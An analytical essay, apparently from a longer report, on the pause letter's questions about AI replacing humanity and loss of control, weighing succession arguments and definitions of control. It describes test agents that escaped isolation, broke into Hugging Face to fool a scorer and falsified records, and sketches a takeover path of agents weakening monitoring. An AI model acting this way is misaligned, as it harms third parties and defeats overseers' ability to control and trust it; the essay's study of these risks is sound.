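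Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it hadn't reached that point. If 80 percent of a doubling comes from AI, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 or 1.8 times, slightly below the twofold threshold. But METR's range extends well above and below that threshold. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report.

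A new technique, which people could have invented without AI's help, might also explain the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but the pattern fitted best if reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed a separate trend. They started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's finding that the acceleration lasted is evidence against a single invention being the full explanation, but reasoning models have also kept improving for a long time, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

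The evidence from other companies is mixed. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, its first publicly released model with that rating. According to *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a Chinese overview from Huxiu (虎嗅网), AI writes more than 75 percent of production code at Google, but only 11.9 percent of proposed code changes there go through with little human involvement. The overview also describes an experiment in which a medium-sized model edited its own internal numbers and improved through eight rounds in a row, gaining 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar maths problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

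Checking the results may be the new bottleneck. In one study that Huxiu cites, verification took between 74.8 and 93.6 percent of the cost of self-improvement, so making everything else free would save about a quarter of the cost at most. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that no study yet shows self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

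A doubling is also much less than Bostrom's argument requires. At twice the old speed, a six-month lead is worth a year of progress at the old rate, far short of a 64-fold advantage. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months. That would require the speed to keep rising as each generation of AI helped build the next. METR's study of Anthropic compares only two years, which is too few to show whether the speed will keep rising or rose only once.

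## Replacement as an end state, and whether it would be bad

Sudden takeover, gradual obsolescence and competitive displacement are ways that nonhuman minds might come to "replace us", in the pause letter's words. "Replace" could mean at least four things. The letter's question about nonhuman minds also assumes that replacement would be bad, and some prominent people in AI disagree.

### Four things "replace us" could mean

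Machines could replace the people of a city in several ways. They could take over jobs such as driving buses and nursing the sick. They could take over positions of authority, setting taxes and sending out the police, perhaps under a mayor who can still overrule them. They could become the dominant species while humans survive, with people living in the city much as foxes do now, wherever the dominant species tolerates them. Or they could replace people entirely, so that no humans are left.

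The letter separately asks whether we should automate away all the jobs, and "replace us" would repeat that question if it meant only that machines would do our work. "Obsolete", which comes just before "replace", already covers people who have nothing useful to do. "Replace" therefore probably refers to authority, dominance or extinction.

The letter doesn't make clear whether "replace" means human extinction or a loss of authority and dominance. One could argue that it means extinction, because the letter's last question, about loss of control of our civilization, already covers authority and dominance. But that question is broad enough to include the one about replacement, so some repetition would be natural. A species can also lose its place without dying out. Later usage doesn't help, since the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Pro-Human AI Declaration uses the word only for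 people's roles.

### The case for succession

Succession is the view that artificial minds may rightly inherit the future from humans. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes people who see AI as "our rightful heir". They think AIs could become morally better than us, so it would be wrong to hold them down or even give them human values. Some accept human extinction as a consequence. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas have gained momentum in recent years, though some supporters explicitly oppose harming people.

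Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early account of machines replacing humans in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. People would live off the robots' work for a time and then fade away, like aged parents whose children have left home. He thought little would be lost, because the machines would be able to remember almost everything about us and would benefit from doing so. He also imagined that individuals could join the machines by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer piece by piece.

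Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, criticized the letter in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (14 April 2023). He accuses the letter's supporters of "othering" AI, or treating it with suspicion because it is different. He expects AI to develop gradually under ordinary law, with many competing companies. AIs might slowly come to own more of the world's wealth than people if they are more patient or more productive. Humans could then live comfortably but "no longer be at the center of running our civilization". He notes that critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their positions under the rules that now decide which humans are in charge.

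Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 percent a year while human wealth grows by 3 percent. After a century, people are about 19 times as rich as they were but own only 12 percent of all wealth.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), Hanson argued that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. For at least ten thousand years, he says, most of this has been culture, not DNA. Developers now train AIs to express and value things such as laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, and those AIs will tend to pass these values and habits on to the AIs they help build. Natural selection generally favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, so he thinks fighting AIs because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

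He compares the letter's supporters to someone who wants to stop people from ever leaving Earth because space is bigger and its inhabitants might one day dominate or kill those who stayed behind. He says that before anyone lives in space, there are no rival sides to take, only two kinds of possible descendant. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he answers the objection that AIs have no DNA by saying that he uses "descendant" as a technical term from the general theory of Darwinian selection, of which evolution through DNA is a special case.

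The definition may be sound, but it doesn't settle how people should act. A tendency isn't right just because selection favours it, and people who use contraception do nothing wrong by having fewer descendants. The space example also leaves out a reason for caution unrelated to prejudice. If there were good evidence that the settlers would come back and kill everyone, people on Earth could reasonably ask for safeguards before the first launch.

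Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that succession is inevitable. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he reasons that no government or organisation runs the world on humanity's behalf, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that either AIs or humans augmented by AI will succeed us.

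The last step is less certain than he suggests, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. He could answer that the gap between AIs and people may be far larger than any gap between people. The claim that succession is inevitable depends on the first step, which rules out everyone agreeing to stop. The letter was a failed attempt at such an agreement, but governments have agreed to restrict other technologies, so one failure is weak evidence that they could never agree to restrict AI.

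Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, so his four steps don't show that people should welcome it. His argument for welcoming it is instead based on the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which copies itself without understanding how it works. Now living things are designing minds that can design others. He thinks we should be proud of this, and in the abstract of a talk, in *The future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as something alien.

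### People now alive, and their consent

Patel replied that kinship isn't enough to make handing over power acceptable. The Nazis were human, and people who thought the next generation would be Nazis would worry about giving them power.

Parents also don't normally expect their children to kill them. Sutton has compared the wish to control AI to wanting a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price. But most people's objection to eight billion deaths doesn't depend on DNA, because those people would lose their plans, children and friends.

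Hanson has argued that the worry applies to any descendants, not just machines. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he took a warning that a machine may destroy what we value, including us, unless somebody programs it not to, and replaced "machine" with "descendant". He thought the warning worked just as well, because the concern is that later beings could have more power and different values. One reader of the LessWrong copy replied that human generations do differ in their values, but seldom have both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

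Hanson argued in his April 2023 essay that law can restrain AIs. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property, but they don't, mainly because they fear being punished or becoming the next victims. AIs that live by the same laws would have the same reasons to behave. This argument is serious as long as people and AIs need the same courts, but it is weaker if people become obsolete, because AIs could then agree to respect one another's property and ignore ours.

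Some versions of utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, can favor replacing humans. Suppose the resources that keep one person alive could run 1,000 digital minds, each with a tenth of the person's well-being. Together, the digital minds would have 100 times the person's well-being. *Eigenism* (2026) warns that by this reasoning humanity is an inefficient obstacle and ought to replace itself.

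The paper's own remedy is to give a mind more moral weight within a community the more irreplaceable its contribution is. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Suppose a project is worth 1 point and needs one person and at least one of nine identical AIs. The person adds the full point unless they join first, which happens in one in ten orders, so their share is 0.9. Each AI gets 0.1 ÷ 9, or about 0.011. Creating many interchangeable AIs therefore adds little moral weight.

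But if the AIs can also do the person's part, all ten members get 0.1 each, and the person counts for no more than any of the AIs. The remedy works only while people contribute something AIs can't, and gradual obsolescence would end that. A simpler reply is that people who already exist have a claim not to die, while minds that are never created lose nothing. Many philosophers reject part of that reply because they think a future full of happy lives is better than an empty one, but they can still object to killing people who already exist.

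Sutton told Patel that he wants any change to be voluntary. This is a large concession, because a family can decline to upload their minds or take orders from an AI, but it can't decline to live in a world where AIs hold the power. He also remarked that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. That is true, but few of them agreed to it, and many object.

### Successors that feel nothing or care about nothing we value

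The letter's "minds" need not be conscious, and if the successors have no experiences, nobody will enjoy the future they build.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a superintelligence built from chips would be what philosophers call a zombie, outwardly like a conscious being but with no inner life. It starts from idealism, the view that consciousness is more fundamental than matter, and holds that only living things, which keep themselves going through metabolism, can be conscious subjects. Many philosophers reject both premises. Some think that the right pattern of information processing would be conscious in any material. Nobody has a test that could settle the matter, so a defender of succession has to risk the whole future on one answer.

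Hanson's April essay sets aside the question of when AIs might become conscious, because it "won't much affect" his analysis. This is reasonable for a forecast of wages and ownership, but not for a judgement that our successors deserve the future.

Consciousness alone wouldn't make an AI a good replacement for humanity, either. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander describes the outcome he fears, in which an unconscious AI whose only aim is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It makes no art, takes no interest in philosophy, and destroys even the records of human history to use their atoms. If this AI were conscious and enjoyed every paperclip, most people would still think that nearly everything of value had been lost.

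Hanson's list of what AIs inherit is meant to answer this. If AIs value friendship, music, law and liberty, the loss is smaller. But the values AIs express in conversation may differ from those that guide them when they act on their own, which is the problem of misaligned AI. Hanson defines an AI as our descendant only to the extent that it has inherited our tendencies, so calling AIs descendants can't show that they have. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he complains that people who fear AI more than future humans can't say much about why. One reason to fear AI more is that future humans will still have bodies, childhoods and a need for company, which produced most human values.

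A commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, a forum debate, distinguishes two kinds of successionist, or person who favours AI replacing humanity. One wants to maximise a quantity, such as intelligence. The other likes particular successors and would, for example, replace every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus. The commenter would be delighted by a wonderful new kind of forest but wouldn't replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety has value. The same reasoning favours adding good artificial minds to the world over replacing people with them. An advocate of human extinction must also argue that people and artificial minds can't share the world, and the usual argument is that keeping people alive takes a lot of resources.

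### Hard cases from *Life 3.0*

Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which the letter cites, describes twelve possible futures. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises them for FLI. Five of them involve some kind of replacement by AI:

| Scenario | What AI replaces | How people see it |
|---|---|---|
| Conquerors | Humanity, by killing everyone | They don't even understand the method |
| Descendants | Humanity, with a graceful exit | They are as proud as parents |
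| Zookeeper | Humans as the dominant species | The few it keeps lament their fate |
| Benevolent Dictator | Human government | Most think it a good thing |
| Protector God | Human control, in secret | They feel in charge, and many doubt that the AI exists |

Conquerors and Zookeeper are easy to reject. Benevolent Dictator is harder to reject, because people are safe and mostly content, and the AI runs society openly. Anyone who thinks only well-being matters should accept it if the AI rules well. People who would still refuse must think that governing ourselves is worth something even when we do it worse. Protector God is a sharper test of that belief, because its inhabitants wrongly believe they run their own lives and get all the satisfaction of doing so.

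In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes someone at a large AI laboratory who expects a real case of this kind, with a hopefully benevolent AI ruling humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. His comparison makes the AI dictator look good because it leaves out a world in which people keep control, which he believed was no longer possible.

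Descendants is the hardest case for the letter's assumption because nobody has to die early. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the one before, eight billion people would fall below a million in about 23 generations, or roughly 700 years. Objections based on violence and broken plans would be much weaker. But the successors might still feel nothing, and whatever they didn't carry on would still be lost.

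Another difficulty is that, in Conn's summary, the AIs give us a graceful exit, "making us view them as our worthy descendants". Parents who are proud of a clever child have usually formed that opinion for themselves. If a much cleverer AI arranged for people to feel proud of it, their approval would be poor evidence that it deserved to inherit, and their consent would be worth little. They would also find it hard to tell whether the AI had caused their pride.

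Keeping AI under human control can be wrong too. In Tegmark's Enslaved God scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill. If it could suffer, this would be slavery. Hanson adds that slaves revolt, and AIs able to resent their position might cause great destruction. He thinks leaving them free would cost owners little, because AIs are easy to copy and competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them.

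### Who decides, and whether anyone could undo it

Even if some form of replacement would be good, the question "Should we?" would leave open who should decide. The drafters answered only that it must not be unelected tech leaders, some of whom have views on succession. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. More recently, he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

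*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 Musk, who had signed the letter, called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us. The post is too short to confirm that reading, and people who want to become digital themselves often reject a future that belongs to AI alone.

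The public seems less keen. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, concludes from a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 Americans that they don't find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. People's answers about imaginary futures depend heavily on how pollsters describe those futures, and Americans are a small part of the "us" in the letter. But the survey is still better evidence of what people would consent to than the opinions of those building the technology.

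Sutton told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wants, because other people want something else. That objection applies at least as strongly to a laboratory that builds humanity's successor, because later generations may be unable to undo that choice, whereas they would still be free to reverse a decision not to build one.

That difference is a reason to wait even for people who expect succession to go well. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that it would be worth 100 points and a 40 percent chance that it would cost 100. Going ahead now is worth:

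0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

If waiting a century reduced the good outcome to 95 points but showed people which outcome to expect, they would go ahead only in the good case:

0.6 × 95 = 57

If they learned nothing during the century, going ahead afterwards would be worth 17 points, slightly less than going ahead now. The case for waiting therefore depends on learning something, such as whether machines can feel or keep their values when nobody is watching, and the letter's six-month pause would hardly be long enough for that.

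Some ways of waiting would also be hard to undo. In Tegmark's 1984 scenario, a surveillance state prevents superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research, and its subjects might find it as hard to remove as a machine in power. In his Self-destruction scenario, humanity kills itself before it builds a superintelligence, through something such as nuclear or biological weapons. If humanity put off the decision, it would have to survive and remain free long enough to make it.

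## What loss of control of our civilization could mean

Waiting to decide about artificial successors helps only if people can still make that decision later and carry it out. The last of the letter's four questions, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", concerns this ability. The letter doesn't define control, and it applies the idea to two different things. Its first paragraph warns that nobody can "reliably control" the digital minds that laboratories are building. In the fourth question, people might lose control of a whole civilisation.

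### Who controls what

Ze Shen Chin and three co-authors complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers who warn about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever people do. A lottery winner didn't control the draw, because another ticket would probably lose.

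Control always belongs to someone and covers some things but not others. A company can lose control of a piece of software and still control its finances. A president can firmly control a country whose citizens control almost nothing.

Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires. Suppose a government wants no patient to wait more than three months for an operation. First, it has to be able to choose that target and replace it later. Second, it has to find out how long patients really wait, decide what to do, and get hospitals to do it. Third, it needs enough doctors and money to cope when an epidemic upsets the plan. Fourth, the hospitals have to share the aim, instead of deleting patients from the list to improve the figures. AI could interfere with any of these without gaining control itself. For example, if lawyers and litigants swamped the courts with fake evidence made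 by AI, the courts would stop working properly.

The best sign that people have lost control is a serious attempt to change course that fails for reasons another attempt couldn't overcome. Results alone, whether good or bad, don't show whether people are still in control. For example, voters who choose a foolish policy are still in control if they can reverse it.

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern AI systems, not civilisations. The European Union's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Bengio, who advised on the letter, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment of the risks. Its definition requires that AI systems operate outside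 anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same words.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a situation as loss of control only if regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between the two as critical. It adds that permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since people could survive indefinitely in a dystopia or on the margins of a world they no longer run.

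Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research found that the definitions conflict even when applied to current AI. If an AI system cheats on a test, its user has arguably failed to direct it reliably, so the European definition could apply. The *International AI Safety Report* definition could not apply, because the user can switch the system off. Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a bounded loss does great damage that people can still contain, and a strict loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They separate the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US national risk assessment.

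To build this scale, they reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to place on it, 4 of them about extinction. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. Their scale is useful for accidents and attacks, but it barely covers cases where people survive and prosper while losing their influence.

### Whether people ever had control

Humanity may have no control to lose because, as Sutton told Patel, nobody runs the world on its behalf. Chin and colleagues mention writers who object to the idea of losing control on these grounds. Chin and colleagues also discuss Watson and Brezovec, who call control a fantasy and think that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it.

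Chin and colleagues reply that this is partly a disagreement about words. Anyone who watches how a system responds, and adjusts its rules and incentives until it does roughly what they want, has real but imperfect control. Groups can also pursue goals without one person in charge. For example, the mathematicians who began working together in France in the 1930s and published as Nicolas Bourbaki relied largely on a shared ideal to stay together as they tried to put modern mathematics on a rigorous footing.

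Humanity has occasionally noticed a problem, agreed on an aim and achieved it. Governments cooperated to wipe out smallpox, which was gone by 1980, and in 1987 they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They have done much worse at cutting greenhouse gas emissions. People's control of their civilisation has always been partial, but they could lose the ability to solve problems together as they did with smallpox.

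### Control in the hands of a few

The drafters' sentence about "unelected tech leaders" suggests that the public could lose control to other people, not just to machines.

If the head of one company owned an obedient superintelligence and used it to run the economy and the police as he liked, almost everyone else would have lost control of their civilisation. Yet this would not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because somebody would control the AI, or the European one, because the company could still direct its model and shut it down. A safety test showing that the model was perfectly obedient would not reassure the people under his rule, since its obedience would be the source of his power.

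The drafters may have meant only that executives shouldn't decide alone whether to run the risk. A year later, Aguirre listed the concentration of power among the dangers, so the wider meaning is plausible, but the sentence doesn't require it.

Whether a loss of control is bad also depends on who loses it. Few people would mind if a tyrant lost control of an army. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might be desirable. The letter's "our" refers to humanity, or at least the public, so it excludes the tyrant's case.

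### Losing control and giving it away

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to systems so opaque, complex or fast that nobody can oversee them properly or has much reason to try. Active loss can be deliberate, if somebody designs or instructs a system to escape control, but researchers have focused mostly on cases in which nobody does.

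The 2026 edition's section on loss of control deals with the active kind and keeps the distinction only in a footnote, which describes passive loss as over-reliance on AI for decisions or other important functions of society. This is a little broader than the earlier wording, so a slow and perfectly transparent system could now count as causing passive loss if people had forgotten how to manage without it.

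Sudden takeover is active loss. But active loss need not be sudden, as Carlsmith's argument shows.

Competitive displacement is a passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) identifies competitive pressure and strong trust in AI systems' decisions as reasons why people hand over control. In the supermarket example, the cautious chain gives control to software because its rival has done so, without the software having to take it.

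Passive loss of control only partly describes gradual obsolescence. It covers managers and ministers who come to rely on AI to make decisions, but not a warehouse worker whose job goes to a robot and who had few decisions to hand over. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such workers lose the bargaining power that gave employers and governments a reason to listen to them.

Bales, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, offers three categories that match the readings better. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people, as in a takeover. In incapacitation, they make people less able to get what they want, much as unemployment would in gradual obsolescence. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future, which is the outcome of competitive displacement.

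Passive loss can also make active loss easier. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong, whether through misaligned AI or just a malfunction. A bank that lets its software move money without approval makes a later mistake or theft easier, even if the software has behaved perfectly so far.

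Active loss produces events that people might notice, such as a system resisting being switched off, but passive loss may produce none, because everything keeps working and nobody tries to change it. Some researchers suggest "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its employees depend too heavily on AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government could do something similar by running its tax office without AI for a week every year. If it were afraid to try, that might also be a sign of dependence.

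### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2026 edition names three conditions for active loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. In February 2026, it judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not combine them over long periods in the real world. Five months later, an accident at OpenAI showed how far agents could already get.

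OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, the main one a prototype it never meant to release. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into parts of the company's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

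About 1,200 agents got in touch with one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some acted as coordinators and gave work to others.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because they already had answers the scorer would have accepted.

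Some agents refused to take part, and others joined after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that held back until another told it to go ahead.

OpenAI was slow to realise what was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agent was its own and said so publicly the next day. Yet one of its teams had seen agents communicating and getting online in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

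OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR did not check this claim, because OpenAI's account was outside the scope of its investigation.

METR's findings also have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked at about 1,300 long transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact confidential material, though METR reported that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did. The falsifications were small, but people would normally use such records to find out whether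 they had lost control.

The answer to whether this was loss of control depends on the definition:

| Definition | What it requires | Did the July incident meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| European code of practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No, because OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the main model |
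| Stix and colleagues | Graded by severity and persistence | Probably a deviation, unless the damage approached $1.4 billion |
| The letter's fourth question | People lose control of their civilisation | No |

The incident was a loss of control of a system because the agents did things OpenAI had tried to prevent, in places it had not allowed them to enter, without OpenAI knowing. The loss was temporary because OpenAI could still stop them.

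Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier, feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. In the path she imagines, agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models. The company hands them more and more of its work until they effectively run it. If governments and armies depend on the company's systems by then, the agents could seize power. She expected agents to be able to take the first of these steps within about six months, but she did not predict a takeover in that time.

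Her percentage is an impression, not a measurement. Agents would hide inside a company, but it is people who would give them the company's operations and then make armies depend on them. Many of the remaining steps are therefore passive loss of control, and people could refuse to take them.

The agents would also need an aim that lasted longer than a test. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their task. Such agents can do serious damage, but they would have no obvious reason to keep power once the test is over.

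In July, Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI investigated, let outsiders examine the evidence and paused some of its training. These responses were late, but people could still notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. The letter's phrase "loss of control of our civilization" would apply if they no longer could, for example because the agents controlled the monitoring or because a country depended on them too much to switch them off.

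### Would superintelligence give power to its makers?

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion*, a 2025 study for FLI, that superintelligent agents would absorb power from people instead of granting it to them. Companies and governments racing to build superintelligence usually assume that whoever builds it will be able to use it. Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 435* that the study "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

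Aguirre says that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. In July, OpenAI's agents broke their limits, but the company could still shut them down. Aguirre argues that people could do almost none of this with a superintelligence.

He gives three arguments. Control is adversarial, so people who try to impose it would be in a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable than themselves. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and in ways too complex for people to direct it meaningfully. Competition also pushes companies to delegate more to AI, which undermines any controls they set up.

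AI systems could work too fast for people to check what they do. If a million copies each think 50 times as fast as a person, as AI 2027 projects, together they do 50 million days of human thinking every day. If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it, a full check would need 5 million people, about the population of New Zealand, all able to understand the work. Other AI systems could do the checking, but people would have to know that they could trust those systems.

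The strongest objection is that people may not need this kind of control. An airline passenger usually can't follow what the pilot is doing, overrule them or stop the plane, but still reaches the chosen destination. Chin and colleagues define control as achieving one's goals, and want to show how people might keep it without directly controlling AI systems. If a superintelligence reliably did what people wanted, they could fail most of Aguirre's tests and still be in control in this sense. His argument would then show that they had lost control of the system, but not of their civilisation.

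But the passenger relies on people who understand flying to license pilots, investigate crashes and dismiss anyone who is dangerous. If Aguirre is right that people couldn't understand or overrule a superintelligence, nobody could do this for one. People also change their minds, and Chin and colleagues themselves require that people be able to set new goals. So at least one of Aguirre's tests, being able to change the system's goals, seems hard to give up. The objection is still a good one, because a gap in speed isn't enough to make Aguirre's case. He also has to show that nobody can build a superintelligence that accepts new goals from people, or that nobody could know they had built one. The July incident shows that developers can't yet guarantee much simpler behaviour, but it doesn't show that they never will.

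The claim that control is adversarial also has critics. A contest requires an opponent with different goals, and some theorists have tried to prove that capable agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these proofs establish less than their supporters think. Bales considers the empowerment of AI speculative enough that calling radical disempowerment likely would require further argument.

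*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would follow if AI had goals of its own, which it accepts might happen. Drawing on evolutionary biology and game theory, it argues that when several groups are each powerful, they often settle into arrangements other than conquest or extermination. Rival states trade, for instance, because war would do both too much harm. A similar arrangement with AI depends on people staying powerful enough to do serious damage in a fight, and gradual obsolescence would undermine that power.

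## Why the letter names no mechanism, and what that cost it

By 2025, Aguirre had three arguments for why people would lose control of a superintelligence. FLI's letter, published two years earlier, contains no such argument, and the drafters don't appear to have explained why. Tegmark discussed the letter at length with Albergotti and The Guardian six months after it came out, and Aguirre reviewed it after a year, but neither raised the subject.

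The nearest thing to an explanation is a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum by Anthony Aguirre (username aaguirre), listed in *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that, in his view, FLI called for a pause because companies were racing to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, not because of "any particular capability or risk".

This explains the demand for a pause, since an inspector can close a theatre for having no fire exits without saying how a fire would start. It explains the question about nonhuman minds less well, because that question concerns a particular risk. The comment is also one person's view, given some time afterwards, while FLI credits the text to its staff as a group. Anyone who wants a fuller explanation has to infer it from what the drafters and signatories said about other things.

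### A letter that many people could sign

The drafters may have left out a mechanism so that people who disagreed about the danger could still sign. The prominent signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's PDF are a mixed group, and it is hard to think of one mechanism they would all have endorsed. They include Nate Soares, who ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has argued for years that language models are less capable than they look. Critch signed two years after he wrote about the production web. The economist Daron Acemoglu, the president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the chief executive of Getty Images also signed.

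For a university course in the spring of 2023, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories what they believed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, including retired academics, law professors and chief executives. Their paper was not peer-reviewed, and they call the sample exceptionally small and biased.

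A large majority of participants did not expect "the apocalyptic scenario" that one of them found in parts of the letter. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that "on average" he shared its sentiment.

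Almost three-quarters of the people the students emailed didn't reply, so the paper can't show what most early signatories believed. If four-fifths of those who didn't reply expected a catastrophe, then so did most of the group. But the paper does show that some experts signed the letter without expecting one.

James Koppel, a software specialist who feared human extinction, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter's purpose was to find "common ground" that would bring in as many people as possible. He had no part in writing it, so this is an informed outsider's guess.

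Some invented numbers show why the guess is reasonable. Of every 100 experts, let 40 find a sudden takeover plausible, 50 gradual obsolescence and 50 competitive displacement, with each opinion independent of the others. A letter about takeover alone could win at most 40 signatures. A letter that names no mechanism could win everyone who finds at least one of them plausible:

100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 85

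However, a letter that offered all three as alternatives could also win 85. So the wish for a broad coalition explains why the drafters didn't choose one mechanism, but not why they gave no examples. They must also have thought that even a passing mention of takeover would put people off.

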